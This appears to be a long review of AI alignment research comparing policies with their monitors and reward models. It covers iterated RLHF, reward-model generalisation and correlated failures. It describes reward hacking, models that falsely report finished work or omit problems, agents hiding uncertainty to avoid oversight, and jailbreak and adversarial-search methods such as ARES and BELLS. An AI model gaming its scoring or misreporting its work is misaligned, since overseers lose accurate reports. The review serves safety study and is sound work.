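Random asking would be much less useful if the wrong goal were harmful, because the agent might do the damage before it asked. The result also limits the case for moving the monitor's job into the policy, since the agent still needs a detector that works on unfamiliar inputs.

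Language models may already have some of this ability. Plaut and his collaborators tested 12 models on 144 simulated tool-use tasks, with and without a prompt that told them to quit if they could not rule out harm or needed more information. With the prompt, the average safety score rose by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, and the average helpfulness score fell by only 0.03. The experiment did not test a prompt that mentioned safety but not quitting, so the gain might come from the reminder to be careful rather than from the option to quit.

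Plaut's theoretical work concerns mistakes that an agent can't undo. If one of two doors leads to permanent reward and the other to permanent loss, an agent that learns only by trial and error can't find out which is which until it is too late. An agent with a human mentor can ask first. Write $R_T$ for the total reward that the agent loses in $T$ steps compared with the mentor, and $Q_T$ for the number of times it asks. Plaut and his coauthors proved that some algorithm achieves

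$$\frac{R_T}{T} \to 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{Q_T}{T} \to 0 \qquad \text{as } T \to \infty,$$

so that the agent's average performance approaches the mentor's while its requests become rarer and rarer. The proof assumes that what the agent learns in one situation carries over to similar ones, and that it can measure perfectly how similar two situations are. Real detectors fall well short of this.

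An agent with bad aims could also hide its uncertainty and avoid asking. Plaut accepts this, and offers the approach as part of training rather than as a way to catch a misaligned policy after release. The idea is to make the agent uncertain about its objective, so that asking helps it find out what it should do. The approach can therefore make a cooperative agent safer, but a company would still need another protection in case the training failed.

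### When test results don't identify the policy

Good behaviour on every available test may not show that training has produced the intended policy, because a different policy might behave just as well on those tests and badly elsewhere. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built models in which this happens. They treat a model as a mixture of simpler policies $\pi_i$ with weights $w_i$ that add up to 1:

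$$\pi_w(y \mid x) = \sum_i w_i\,\pi_i(y \mid x).$$

In their mathematical version, reinforcement learning changes only the weights. Each weight depends on a logit $\eta_i$, which changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\eta_i}{dt} = w_i\,(r_i - \bar r),$$

where $r_i$ is the average reward that policy $i$ earns on the training tasks and $\bar r$ is the average for the whole mixture. How a policy behaves on any other task appears nowhere in the equation. Barzdukas and colleagues proved that the weight of every policy with less than the highest reward shrinks to zero. If two policies tie for the highest reward, the one that starts with more weight gains further on the other.

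The researchers labelled multiple-choice science questions either A or B and fine-tuned a small model, Gemma 3 1B Instruct, to imitate two characters. "Alice" answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, while "Bob" does the reverse. The fine-tuned model behaved like each of them about half the time. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning to questions with label A only, rewarding correct answers. Accuracy under label A rose from 0.40 to 0.63, while accuracy on the same questions under label B fell from 0.40 to zero. The model could still answer the questions, but it now behaved like Alice almost every time, so it refused under label B. Training under label B instead made it behave like Bob.

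The effect also appeared in a larger mixture of 20 policies, each of which answered under three of six labels and refused under the others. Training on three labels brought accuracy to about 60% on those labels and to zero on the other three. In another version, the labels were years, and each policy stopped answering after 2024, 2025 or 2026. Training on questions from 2025 and then 2026 improved the answers for each year in turn, but accuracy for 2027 stayed at zero. A developer who keeps retraining a policy on recent tasks could similarly fix each year's failures without preventing the next year's.

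Barzdukas and colleagues built these failures in, and they offer the results only as proof that such failures are possible. None of their mixtures contained a policy that answered under every label. Suppose the first mixture had also contained "Carol", a policy that answers correctly under both A and B. Under label A, Carol would earn the same reward as Alice, so by the theorem the starting weights would determine which of the two gained on the other. How likely a real policy is to fail in this way therefore depends on what the model has learned before reinforcement learning, and the experiment provides no evidence about that.

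The objection still applies to the results on beneficial traits. A policy that behaves well only in situations that resemble an evaluation could score as highly as one that behaves well everywhere, and some models can tell evaluations from real use and behave differently in the two. The gains on real traffic make this less likely to be the full explanation, but real traffic contains few of the high-stakes situations where a failure would matter most.

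Some alignment researchers complain more generally that many plans depend on a step of "magic" OOD generalisation, in which the developer trains a model on cases that people can check and hopes it will behave well on cases they can't. In a good plan, the developer would avoid this step, show that the plan relies on it less than rival plans do, or test it until people understand it. Applied too strictly, this standard would rule out nearly all machine learning, since training on enough examples has often worked before anyone could explain why. By this standard, the health-only experiment is a useful test of the step, but it doesn't explain why good behaviour spread from medical advice to programming or where it would stop spreading.

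An agent's success at generalising skills is weak evidence that it will generalise values well, because mistakes in skill are corrected more readily than mistakes in values. An agent that misunderstands a programming library gets an error when its code fails, but one that has learned to please people at the expense of helping them gets no error and may even get better ratings.

The complaint applies equally to the models that oversee the policy, since developers also rely on these models in cases that people can't check. A developer who shifts work from the policy to these models therefore still needs evidence that the models' judgements will generalise.

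## The case against ranking one above the other

Some researchers doubt that either the policy or the models that oversee it deserve priority in general. One argument is that people can correct a weak reward model as training goes on, so its weaknesses raise the cost of training more than the danger. Another is that harm usually occurs only when the policy and its overseer fail on the same case, so improving either one may prevent a lot of harm or almost none.

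### Correcting the reward model during training

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied to FAR.AI in 2023 that RLHF already copes with weak reward models. Suppose a reward model overrates confident nonsense, so training pushes the policy towards it. The nonsense then appears in the pairs of answers that raters see. The raters mark it down, the developer retrains the reward model on their choices, and nonsense stops earning high scores. The policy may then find another error in the reward model, which the raters correct in the same way.

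If this works, the reward model only has to be roughly right about the current policy's answers until the next batch of labels arrives. A weaker reward model needs new labels more often, which makes training less sample-efficient. Greenblatt thought this inefficiency was already acceptable, was shrinking as models grew, and would keep shrinking under commercial pressure. He also thought the failures were mostly benign. A policy doesn't have to be very capable to exploit its reward model, and its answers get worse when it does, so companies should notice the problem early and fix it.

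The argument depends on raters being able to recognise a bad answer. It also applies only to training, because a filter that must stop a catastrophic output has to work before the next batch of labels arrives. Greenblatt agreed that a fully reliable overseer would be very valuable as a filter.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested the effect of fresh labels over four rounds of training. The policy had 410 million parameters, the main reward models had 70 million, and a larger reward model with 7 billion stood in for human raters. In each round, the policy wrote new pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, the larger reward model picked one answer from each pair, and the researchers trained a new reward model and then the policy.

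In the first round, long training drove the policy's true score below zero. By the fourth, this no longer happened if the policy restarted from its original state each round, even when the reward model was trained only on the newest comparisons. The improvement therefore did not depend on having more labels in total, though keeping the comparisons from every round worked better. The gains levelled off after about three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after four. The results support Greenblatt's account for small models with a rater that the policy could not fool.

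### Whether people could label fast enough

Adam Gleave, the head of FAR.AI, accepted much of this. He thought the worst outcome in ordinary RLHF was probably a policy that moved from one exploit to the next, which would be useless but not very dangerous. He was less sure that the number of labels needed would stay manageable. If each correction also fixes similar errors, that number might grow in proportion to the difficulty of the problem, but if people have to correct most errors one by one, it could grow exponentially. The reward model would then save no work compared with having people score the policy's answers directly.

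Gleave expected this drawback to matter most when companies train policies to exceed human ability. RLHF can succeed with little training when it only brings out skills the model has already learned from text. Teaching a new skill takes much longer, which gives the policy more time to find the reward model's errors before new labels arrive. Greenblatt replied that a model may have to be more capable than people to predict their writing well, so bringing out existing skills might be enough.

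To establish the exponential cost, Gleave would have to show that corrections carry over poorly to new errors, and that a policy in ordinary training reaches those errors faster than people can label them. The Go experiments partly support the first claim, since an adversary soon beat the hardened program with a variant of the original attack. They provide little evidence about the second, because nothing like a KL penalty restrained the adversary.

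There is a proven route to exponential cost in the theory of RLHF, though for a different reason. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, studied how many comparisons an algorithm needs as the range of true rewards widens. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a small error in the estimated chance of winning can hide a large error in reward:

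$$|\hat r - r^*| \approx \frac{|\hat P - P^*|}{\sigma'(d)}, \qquad \sigma'(d) \approx e^{-d} \text{ for large } d.$$

Here $\hat r$ and $r^*$ are an answer's estimated and true rewards, $\hat P$ and $P^*$ are the estimated and true chances that it beats another answer, and $d$ is the true reward gap between the two answers.

For example, an answer with a reward of 10 loses to an answer with a reward of 0 about once in 22,000 comparisons, and an answer with a reward of 11 loses about once in 60,000. Telling the two good answers apart by comparing each with the zero-reward answer would take hundreds of thousands of comparisons. If raters compare the two good answers directly, the better one wins 73% of the time, and a few dozen comparisons are enough. Chen and colleagues' algorithm therefore periodically switches to a better policy for generating the second answer. They proved that the number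 of comparisons it needs grows only polynomially with the reward range, whereas the bounds proved for earlier algorithms grow exponentially.

The proof does not count the errors that a policy can exploit, so it doesn't refute Gleave. But it shows that exponential scaling may come from the choice of which answers to compare, and that better algorithms can sometimes remove it.

Greenblatt also pointed to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on raters' choices without a separate reward model. Gleave suspected that DPO only hides the problem. Its formula comes from the same objective as RLHF, so the policy's probabilities imply a reward for every answer. These rewards can also be wrong on unfamiliar answers.

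### Whether the failures stay harmless

Gleave's other answer is that if training rewards bad behaviour even briefly before the correction arrives, it may strengthen a part of the policy that works against its developers. Later training might remove that part or make it better at fooling the training process. Greenblatt doubted that brief training on a series of different exploits would much affect how a policy generalises, and Gleave later said his wider concern did not depend on this point.

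The argument would need evidence that the reward model's errors reward something more purposeful than nonsense, that the resulting tendency survives correction, and that the correction teaches the policy to hide it. Emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrow misbehaviour starts to misbehave more broadly, makes the first step more plausible. Redwood Research has also reported that some recent models appear to exploit flawed scoring because doing so raises their score, which suggests a general tendency rather than a collection of separate tricks.

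Wolf and colleagues found that over-optimisation can do lasting damage to a policy. When they continued training a policy that had already over-optimised, its average true score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round, although reset policies kept improving. They attribute this partly to a loss of variety in the policy's answers. A policy that gives nearly the same answer every time rarely produces a better one for training to reinforce. The result is not evidence that the policy learned to hide anything.

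Gleave had suggested a remedy of this kind. The developer would train the policy, collect labels on its answers, return it to an earlier checkpoint and repeat the training with the corrected reward model. The final policy would never have received a reward for the mistake that the labels exposed. The drawback is the repeated training, and Wolf and colleagues note that constant resets also limit what the policy can gain from longer training.

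Greenblatt's later observations complicate his claim that failures are mostly benign. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from April 2026, he describes models that claim to have finished work when they haven't, and that leave problems out of their reports. He mainly blames how developers grade hard-to-check tasks during reinforcement learning. He gives about a 70% chance that the behaviour he describes will be greatly reduced within a year, but is "somewhat skeptical" that commercial incentives alone will fix the harder-to-measure versions.

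This is not a full reversal. In 2023 Greenblatt called a failure benign when the reward model mispredicted the raters' choices, and he treated raters being fooled as a separate problem. Misleading reports on hard-to-check work may be failures of the second kind, which new labels from the same raters would not correct. Such failures may also become harder to notice as models improve. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) concludes that more capable models exploit their scoring in more sophisticated ways. Greenblatt's argument is therefore convincing for errors that people can see, but much less so for errors they can't.

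### Failures that coincide

A monitor's recall can change when the policy improves. Suppose an agent produces 100,000 outputs, of which 1,000 are harmful. Of these, 900 are easy to spot, and the monitor catches 99% of them. The other 100 are hard to spot, and it catches 20%. The number that slip through is

$$900 \times 0.01 + 100 \times 0.80 = 9 + 80 = 89.$$

The table compares several improvements.

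| Change | Easy cases missed | Hard cases missed | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 80 | 89 |
| Policy produces 500 fewer easy cases | 4 | 80 | 84 |
| Policy produces half as many of both kinds | 4.5 | 40 | 44.5 |
| Monitor catches 60% of hard cases | 9 | 40 | 49 |
| Policy halves both kinds and monitor catches 60% of hard cases | 4.5 | 20 | 24.5 |

Removing 500 easy cases halves the number of harmful outputs but prevents only 5 of the 89 misses. The monitor's overall recall falls from 91.1% to 83.2%, although the monitor has not changed. A team that assumed constant recall would expect 44.5 misses and get 84.

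On average, preventing one hard case does as much good as preventing 80 easy ones. But the team can reduce misses on hard cases by improving either the policy or the monitor. If the policy produced 50 fewer hard cases and the same number of easy ones, 49 harmful outputs would go undetected, the same number as with the better monitor. The choice depends on which improvement takes fewer resources. It also depends on what the team has already done, because the better monitor prevents 40 misses with the original policy but only 20 once the policy produces half as many harmful outputs.

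An improved policy can make the whole system less safe. If training removed 500 easy cases but added 10 hard ones, the policy would produce 490 fewer harmful outputs, yet 92 would go undetected instead of 89. *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) looked for this effect in a driving simulation. A neural network drove the car, and a separate monitor detected obstacles with a laser scanner and triggered emergency braking. The researchers saved the network at several stages of training and recorded the drives that ended in a crash. They then replayed each drive with the monitor on to see whether it would have prevented the crash.

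Further training could lower the share of crashes that the monitor prevented. It could also make the driving network safer on its own but the car as a whole less safe. The simulation was simple, so it shows that the effect can happen, not how common it is. Still, the result means a company can't measure a monitor's recall once and keep using the figure after updating the policy.

Cases that are hard for the policy are especially likely to be hard for its overseer too if the two models make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models that both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly chose the same wrong answer. Agreement was higher between accurate models, and between models with the same developer or base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' errors become more alike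 as the models become more capable, even after correcting for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. An overseer from another developer may therefore help, but its errors are unlikely to be fully independent of the policy's.

Adding more judges has a similar limit. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that a panel can't identify an error that all its members endorse, so the developer needs an outside source of truth. But multiple-choice mistakes are only an indirect guide to safety failures, and a policy may write something harmful that a copy of the same model would easily recognise as harmful.

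A team could measure the overlap by having people check outputs that the monitor passed. In the example, assuming no false alarms, the checkers would find one harmful output in about 1,100. At that rate, it makes sense to deliberately search for shared failures.

### Repairing both models

Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) built such a search for a policy and its reward model in *ARES*. An attacking model combines a harmful topic, a persona, a goal and a persuasive tactic into a request that sounds legitimate, such as a forensics expert asking for a deepfake to show to a jury. It also writes a harmful answer and a safe one. The policy then writes its own answer, which a judge model rates from 0 (safe) to 5. The results fall into three types.

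- In type A, the reward model gives a high score to the attacker's harmful answer, but the policy does not produce such an answer itself.
- In type B, the policy gives a harmful answer, and the reward model correctly gives it a low score.
- In type C, the policy gives a harmful answer and the reward model gives it a high score.

Type C is the coinciding failure, because further training would reinforce the harmful answer. When a combination succeeds, the search becomes more likely to reuse its parts and to use related ones.

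Liang and colleagues first repair the reward model using types A and C, then train the policy on the requests from types B and C, with the repaired reward model supplying the scores. Both stages include ordinary helpfulness data and examples of harmless requests that look alarming. The policy was Qwen3-1.7B, the reward model was the 4-billion-parameter Skywork-RM-Qwen3-4B, and the attackers were two models with about 8 billion parameters each.

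The safety rate is the share of answers that the judge rated completely safe. The table gives it for two sets of harmful requests, StrongReject and HarmBench, together with the rate of wrong refusals on harmless requests.

| Training | StrongReject | HarmBench | Wrong refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.07 |
| Both models repaired with general safety data | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.09 |
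| Policy alone repaired with ARES data | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| Both models repaired with ARES data | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.10 |

Liang and colleagues argue that if developers repaired only the policy, a flawed reward model would perpetuate the failures. Yet repairing only the policy achieved more than half of the improvement on both tests. Repairing the reward model as well cut unsafe answers on HarmBench from 14% to 5%. The version that repaired both used more data (4,000 samples, against 3,000 requests for the policy-only version), but that probably doesn't explain the gap, because it already reached 0.91 on HarmBench with 2,000 samples.

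The choice of cases mattered about as much as the choice of which model to repair. When the search stopped favouring successful combinations, repairing both models gave safety rates of only 0.91 on StrongReject and 0.88 on HarmBench, close to the rates from repairing the policy alone with the better-chosen cases.

A second search succeeded in 4.3% of attempts, compared with 63.5% before the repair. It covered the same kinds of single-message request, so the drop doesn't show that the repaired models would resist attacks in long conversations or attacks on agents that use tools. Liang and colleagues describe many of the remaining failures as ambiguous and think removing them would make the policy refuse too much.

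The repaired reward model's average accuracy on safety comparisons also rose, from 93.2% to 97.6%. But Liang and colleagues did not use it to train a policy on ordinary requests alone, so their results don't separate the benefit of a better reward model from the benefit of training the policy on the requests where it had failed.

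## Whether judging generalises better than acting

The claim that judging generalises better than acting can mean two things. A judge may make fewer mistakes than a policy on the training distribution, because judging is easier to learn, and so have a lower risk $\mathcal{R}_P$. Or a judge may lose less accuracy than a policy when the distribution changes, and so have a smaller extra risk $\Delta$. Only the second meaning concerns OOD generalisation, but people often argue for it with evidence for the first.

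### Millidge's five arguments

The AI researcher Beren Millidge makes the broadest case that judging generalises better than acting. He thinks an AI system's alignment will probably generalise further than its capabilities, because good aims mostly require judging outcomes, while capabilities require bringing them about. He was responding to the opposite view, that a system that behaves well today may keep its skills but lose its good aims as it grows more powerful.

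Millidge points out that reward models are easy to train. A developer can often make one by adding a single layer or a small network to a language model, and language models already judge ethical questions about as well as people do. A judge can also treat anything doubtful as bad, whereas an agent has to explore to get things done. His third argument comes from complexity theory, where checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Fourth, he thinks most human problems come from not knowing what we want or being unable to get it, and few come from mistaking bad outcomes for good ones. Finally, he points out that young children know what they want long before they can bring it about.

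These arguments support the claim that judging is easy more strongly than the claim that it generalises. The extra layer needs little training because the language model underneath has already done most of the learning. A proof checker works on unfamiliar proofs because the rules of logic are the same for every proof, but a reward model has to infer its standard from examples and may infer the wrong one. A child who dislikes a meal can hardly be wrong about disliking it, whereas a reward model has to predict what other people would prefer.

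Millidge adds that even a reward model that generalises well may have weaknesses, which a policy could find if it optimises directly against the reward model without restraint, especially if one model is much more powerful than the other. His claim therefore covers ordinary unfamiliar cases, but not the loss of accuracy that optimisation can cause.

### Simple judges and complicated policies

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) offers a theory of why judging might be easier to learn than acting. A company can train a policy directly on raters' choices, as DPO does, or it can train a reward model on those choices first and then use that model to train the policy. The paper tries to explain why the second method usually produces a better policy, even though the reward model learns from the same choices and its scores therefore add no information about what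 people want.

Swamy and colleagues proved that the two routes lead to the same policy under ideal conditions. Suppose that reward models and policies can represent exactly the same set of scores, where a policy's score for an answer is the logarithm of the probability it gives that answer. Suppose also that training rewards the policy for keeping its answers varied. The best policy for a reward $r$ then gives each answer a probability proportional to $e^{r(x,y)}$, so for any two answers to the same prompt

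$$\log \pi_r(y_1 \mid x) - \log \pi_r(y_2 \mid x) = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2).$$

Under the Bradley–Terry model, only this difference affects the predicted choice. The policy therefore predicts the raters' choices exactly as well as the reward model does, so finding the best reward model first has no benefit.

In their experiments, however, training a policy through a reward model produced better summaries than training it directly on the comparisons. Both methods used the same starting model, comparisons and DPO algorithm. In the reward-model method, the policy wrote 25 summaries for each prompt, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained the policy on the best and the worst. Without any new human labels, this even improved a policy that had already been trained directly.

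One possible reason is that reward models generalise better out of distribution than policies. Swamy and colleagues doubted this because it was unclear why two models with the same starting point and data should generalise differently. They compared reward models that have a separate scoring layer with others that compute the score from a policy's own probabilities. Those with a separate layer were more accurate on new comparisons from the training distribution and better at choosing the best summary from a batch written by another policy. As the batches grew, the reward models' ranking on this second task came to match their ranking on the original distribution perfectly. The advantage on other policies' summaries may therefore come from a lower $\mathcal{R}_P$, with no difference in $\Delta$.

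Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that a reward function is often simpler than the best policy for it. They give the example of a maze, where a model can recognise a good route by checking that the route reaches the goal without passing through a wall, but to find one it has to know which way to go at every point. If simpler functions take fewer examples to learn, a modest number of comparisons may be enough to learn the reward. Reinforcement learning then only has to search among policies that are optimal for some simple reward, a much smaller set than all possible policies.

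Recognising a good summary apparently doesn't take a very large model, which fits this explanation. In their experiments, a reward model much smaller than the policy chose summaries almost as well as one of the same size, and a much larger one did no better.

But the explanation depends on an assumption about how neural networks learn. If reward models and policies are the same kind of network, there are as many possible judges as policies, so counting them gives no reason to expect judges to need fewer examples. Swamy and colleagues instead rely on evidence that training tends to find simple functions first. This tendency could be harmful under a distribution shift, because a shortcut such as scoring answers by their length is also a simple reward function. The theory gives good reason to expect judges to learn from fewer examples, but not to expect them to do well on unfamiliar data.

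### Why implicit reward models do worse

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, studied the same two kinds of reward model and reached a different explanation for the gap between them. An explicit reward model has a separate scoring layer, and an implicit one uses a language model's own probabilities:

$$r_{\text{explicit}}(x,y) = \langle u, h_{x,y} \rangle, \qquad r_{\text{implicit}}(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

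Here $h_{x,y}$ is the model's activations after it reads the prompt and the answer, $u$ is the weights of the scoring layer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy and $\beta$ is a positive constant. Both kinds can start from the same language model and train on the same comparisons with the same loss.

Earlier researchers found that implicit reward models generalise worse than explicit ones, especially out of distribution. The generation-verification gap seems to explain this. Raising an answer's implicit reward also makes the model more likely to write that answer, so an implicit reward model might have to learn to generate good answers as well as recognise them. If that were the reason, their poor results would be evidence that judging generalises better than acting.

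Razin and colleagues proved that an implicit reward model doesn't have to learn to generate. Suppose it must score every correct answer at least $\delta$ above every incorrect one. It can do so even if its total probability of writing a correct answer satisfies

$$\pi(\text{correct} \mid x) \le e^{\delta/\beta}\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{correct} \mid x).$$

This is because the reward depends on how much an answer's probability has changed, and a tiny probability can grow many times and still be tiny. With $\delta = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, for example, the factor is $e^5$, or about 148. A model that started with one chance in a billion of writing a correct answer could become a perfect judge while that chance stayed below about one in 6.7 million.

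Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking such a route is easy, but finding one is believed to be very hard in general. Each prompt described a network with at least one Hamiltonian cycle, and each answer listed the points in some order. In each pair of answers, the chosen one was a valid cycle and the rejected one was not. They trained both kinds of reward model from Pythia-1B, a billion-parameter language model. On new networks, the implicit reward model ranked 99.3% of pairs correctly and the explicit one 98.0%. When they had the implicit model write cycles, it produced no correct ones, even for the networks in its training data.

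Their own explanation is that implicit reward models rely too much on the exact words of an answer. For an explicit reward model whose activations stay fixed, one training step on a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ changes the score of some other answer $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$ by

$$\eta\, g\, \langle h_{\bar x,\bar y},\; h_{x,y_w} - h_{x,y_l} \rangle,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $g$ is a positive number that is larger when the model ranks the pair wrongly. The score rises if the activations for $\bar y$ are more like those for the chosen answer than those for the rejected one. Activations often reflect meaning, so a chosen answer can also raise the score of a paraphrase. For an implicit reward model, the change depends on which words the two answers share. If they use different words for the same idea, training on one can lower the score of the other.

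Razin and colleagues produced this failure in a small experiment. They trained explicit and implicit reward models on prompts that ask a model whether it agrees with a statement, teaching them to prefer four answers that expressed agreement over four that expressed disagreement. Both kinds ranked the original answers perfectly. When the researchers reworded the answers, the explicit reward models still ranked all of them correctly, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time and otherwise preferred the answers that expressed disagreement.

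The results were more mixed on realistic data. The table shows the average accuracy of reward models built from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Guessing would score 50%.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same distribution | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated answers | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
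| Maths | Same distribution | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Maths | Maths from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Explicit reward models handled new wording better than implicit ones, but implicit ones did better when models trained on chat judged maths and code. Both kinds did little better than guessing on chat and code when trained on maths, even though an explicit reward model can be nearly perfect on the subject it was trained on.

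Swamy and colleagues counted the lower accuracy of implicit reward models as support for their theory, reasoning that such a model has to learn something more complicated. The Hamiltonian-cycle result weakens that support but doesn't refute the theory, and Razin and colleagues accept that the generation-verification gap may still explain why DPO tends to produce worse policies than RLHF. Explicit and implicit reward models are both judges, so comparing them can't establish whether judges generalise better than policies.

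### One model in both roles

A more direct comparison has the same model judge requests and respond to them. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) does this as part of BELLS, a benchmark for misuse detectors. BELLS has 990 plain requests, split equally between benign, borderline and harmful, and more than 5,000 jailbreaks. Some jailbreaks disguise the text, for example by writing it backwards, some present the request as a story or role-play, and others come from a language model that keeps revising the request until it works.

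Mariaccia and colleagues tested specialised products alongside general language models, which they told to output 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a benign one. The BELLS score gives a quarter of its weight to the share of jailbreaks detected, a quarter to the share of plain harmful requests detected, and half to avoiding false alarms on benign requests. A system that never flags anything would therefore score 0.5.

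| System | Type | BELLS score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | general | 0.926 |
| Grok 2 | general | 0.896 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | general | 0.890 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | general | 0.851 |
| DeepSeek V3 | general | 0.839 |
| Mistral Large | general | 0.825 |
| NeMo | specialised | 0.820 |
| Lakera | specialised | 0.810 |
| LLM Guard | specialised | 0.700 |
| LangKit | specialised | 0.665 |
| Prompt Guard | specialised | 0.646 |

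Every general model scored higher than every specialised product. The best product, NeMo, was itself a general model, GPT-3.5, with a more elaborate prompt. LLM Guard detected some sophisticated jailbreaks, but in 9 of the 11 categories of harm it detected no plain harmful requests. It had apparently learned what jailbreaks look like, which doesn't help it detect a direct question about how to build a bomb.

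The general models did not do best on every kind of request. They detected between 3% and 30% of harmful requests for expert advice, compared with 43% for Lakera and 47% for Llama Guard 4, a moderation model from Meta that was tested only on plain requests. GPT-4 may also have had a small advantage because the researchers used it for the first round of labelling. The main experiments date from January and February 2025, so the scores are for models that are now old. The benchmark also did not include the classifiers that large AI companies use internally.

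Mariaccia and colleagues then found that the general models often didn't refuse requests that they themselves classified as harmful. The mismatch was about 30% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and more than 50% for Mistral Large. These figures may slightly overstate the problem, because the chart they come from also counts requests that a model classified as benign but refused.

This is the best evidence so far that a model can judge a situation correctly even when it acts badly in it. Both roles used the same weights, so the model must have known enough to recognise the harm. A company could make use of this by asking the model to classify each request before answering it, as Mariaccia and colleagues suggest.

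It is less clear whether the judgement itself generalises better. Many jailbreaks work by telling the policy to play a character or continue a story. Their inventors wanted an answer, so they had little reason to make the request look harmless to a classifier. An attacker who knew about the classifier would try to fool both it and the policy. Refusing also sacrifices helpfulness that the model's training rewarded, whereas outputting 1 to flag a request does not, so some of the mismatch may come from how developers balanced helpfulness against caution rather than from a failure to generalise.

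### Choosing gambles and ranking answers

Judges seem to have an even larger advantage on a 2026 benchmark of risk aversion, which some researchers want to instil in AI agents as a safeguard in case the agents have bad aims. A risk-averse agent would tend to prefer a likely but modest payment for cooperating with people over a small chance of seizing enormous resources. Developers can only afford to train this preference with small prizes, so it has to generalise to much larger ones.

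The target is a precise degree of caution. The agent should value an amount of money $x$ according to

$$u(x) = -e^{-0.01x},$$

with $x$ in dollars. A coin flip for $100 is then worth about $38 to the agent, so it should take a certain $40 instead. But it should still prefer a 75% chance of $600 to a certain $5.

Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, trained the language model Qwen3-8B on gambles with prizes of up to $100, then tested it on prizes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger. Before training, it chose the cooperative option about 2% of the time. Training on worked answers raised this to around 70%, DPO to 52%, and steering the model's activations to 39%. In 99.6% of pairs in a separate experiment, a reward model ranked cautious reasoning above reasoning that was indifferent to risk or too cautious.

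The reward model had an easier task than the policy, so its near-perfect accuracy and the policy's 30% failure rate do not show that judging generalised better than acting. The reward model only had to prefer the right one of two finished pieces of reasoning, so guessing would have been right half the time. The policy had to work out the values of the gambles and choose for itself, and before training it was wrong 98% of the time. The reward model might also have relied on an obvious feature of the text, such as which formula the reasoning used, without checking whether the choice was correct.

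It is also unclear whether the 99.6% is an OOD result. In their summary, Zhang and colleagues specify astronomical stakes for the policies' figures but don't specify the stakes for the reward model's. For a fair comparison, the policy would write several answers to each astronomical-stakes question and the reward model would pick one. Researchers could then compare the share of cooperative picks with the policy's usual 70%.

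The policy's figure also depends on how it was trained. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wrote descriptions of an agent with the target attitude to risk and trained models to behave as if a description were always in their prompt. They trained on open-ended decisions about topics such as personal finance and charity, and left out menus of gambles with numerical probabilities. They compared these models with others trained on the benchmark's own questions.

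They then changed the form of the decision, replacing the probabilities with words such as "likely" in some tests and requiring the model to act through a software tool or divide up a budget freely in others. On two Qwen models, the best character-trained versions made the right choice 90% and 95% of the time on average, while the models trained on the benchmark's questions did so between 46% and 57% of the time. Without a list of options to choose from, the benchmark-trained models often kept to the format of their training answers and put the whole budget into the gamble.

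The result was different on two Gemma models, where the benchmark-trained versions did as well as the character-trained ones or better. The Qwen figures are also for the best of 12 descriptions, and the average was lower. Still, the gap between training methods on Qwen was larger than the apparent gap between the policy's 70% and the reward model's 99.6%. Any comparison of a judge with a policy could therefore depend heavily on how each was trained.

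Dhoot and colleagues class even the astronomical-stakes questions as in-distribution. These questions keep the format of the benchmark's training data and mostly change the size of the numbers. A policy can evidently handle an enormous change in stakes but fail when it isn't given a menu of options, so the choice of distribution shift matters as much for policies as it did for Razin and colleagues' reward models.

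### What reward models learn to judge

The GENIES benchmark (Clymer and colleagues, 2023) tests reward models under a wider range of shifts, using 69 pairs of training and test datasets. In some pairs the two datasets are simply very different, while other pairs test for a particular mistake. The largest model tested was LLaMA-30B.

The reward models did surprisingly well on subjects very different from those they were trained on. After training on Python programming problems, LLaMA-30B chose the better answer to questions about US history 84% of the time. It also generalised from ordinary Python to a version of the language with altered rules, and from easy visual puzzles to much harder ones. These results might suggest that the model had learned a general idea of what it means to follow an instruction.

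The tests for particular mistakes suggest otherwise. One simplified example asks for the name of an animal that barks and forbids capital letters, but mentions that an answer in capitals would earn $100. Reward models trained on ordinary instructions often preferred the answer that broke the rule and would earn the money. They also preferred accurate answers when the instruction explicitly asked for a wrong one, and favoured answers that repeated common misconceptions.

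Clymer and colleagues found that the reward models often favoured the answer to which the original language model gave a higher probability, meaning the one that read more like ordinary internet text. Across the test data, the LLaMA-30B reward model chose this answer 70% of the time, but chose the one that followed the instruction only 66% of the time. This counts against the idea that a judge avoids the weaknesses of a generator, since the judge's mistakes resembled those of the language model it came from.

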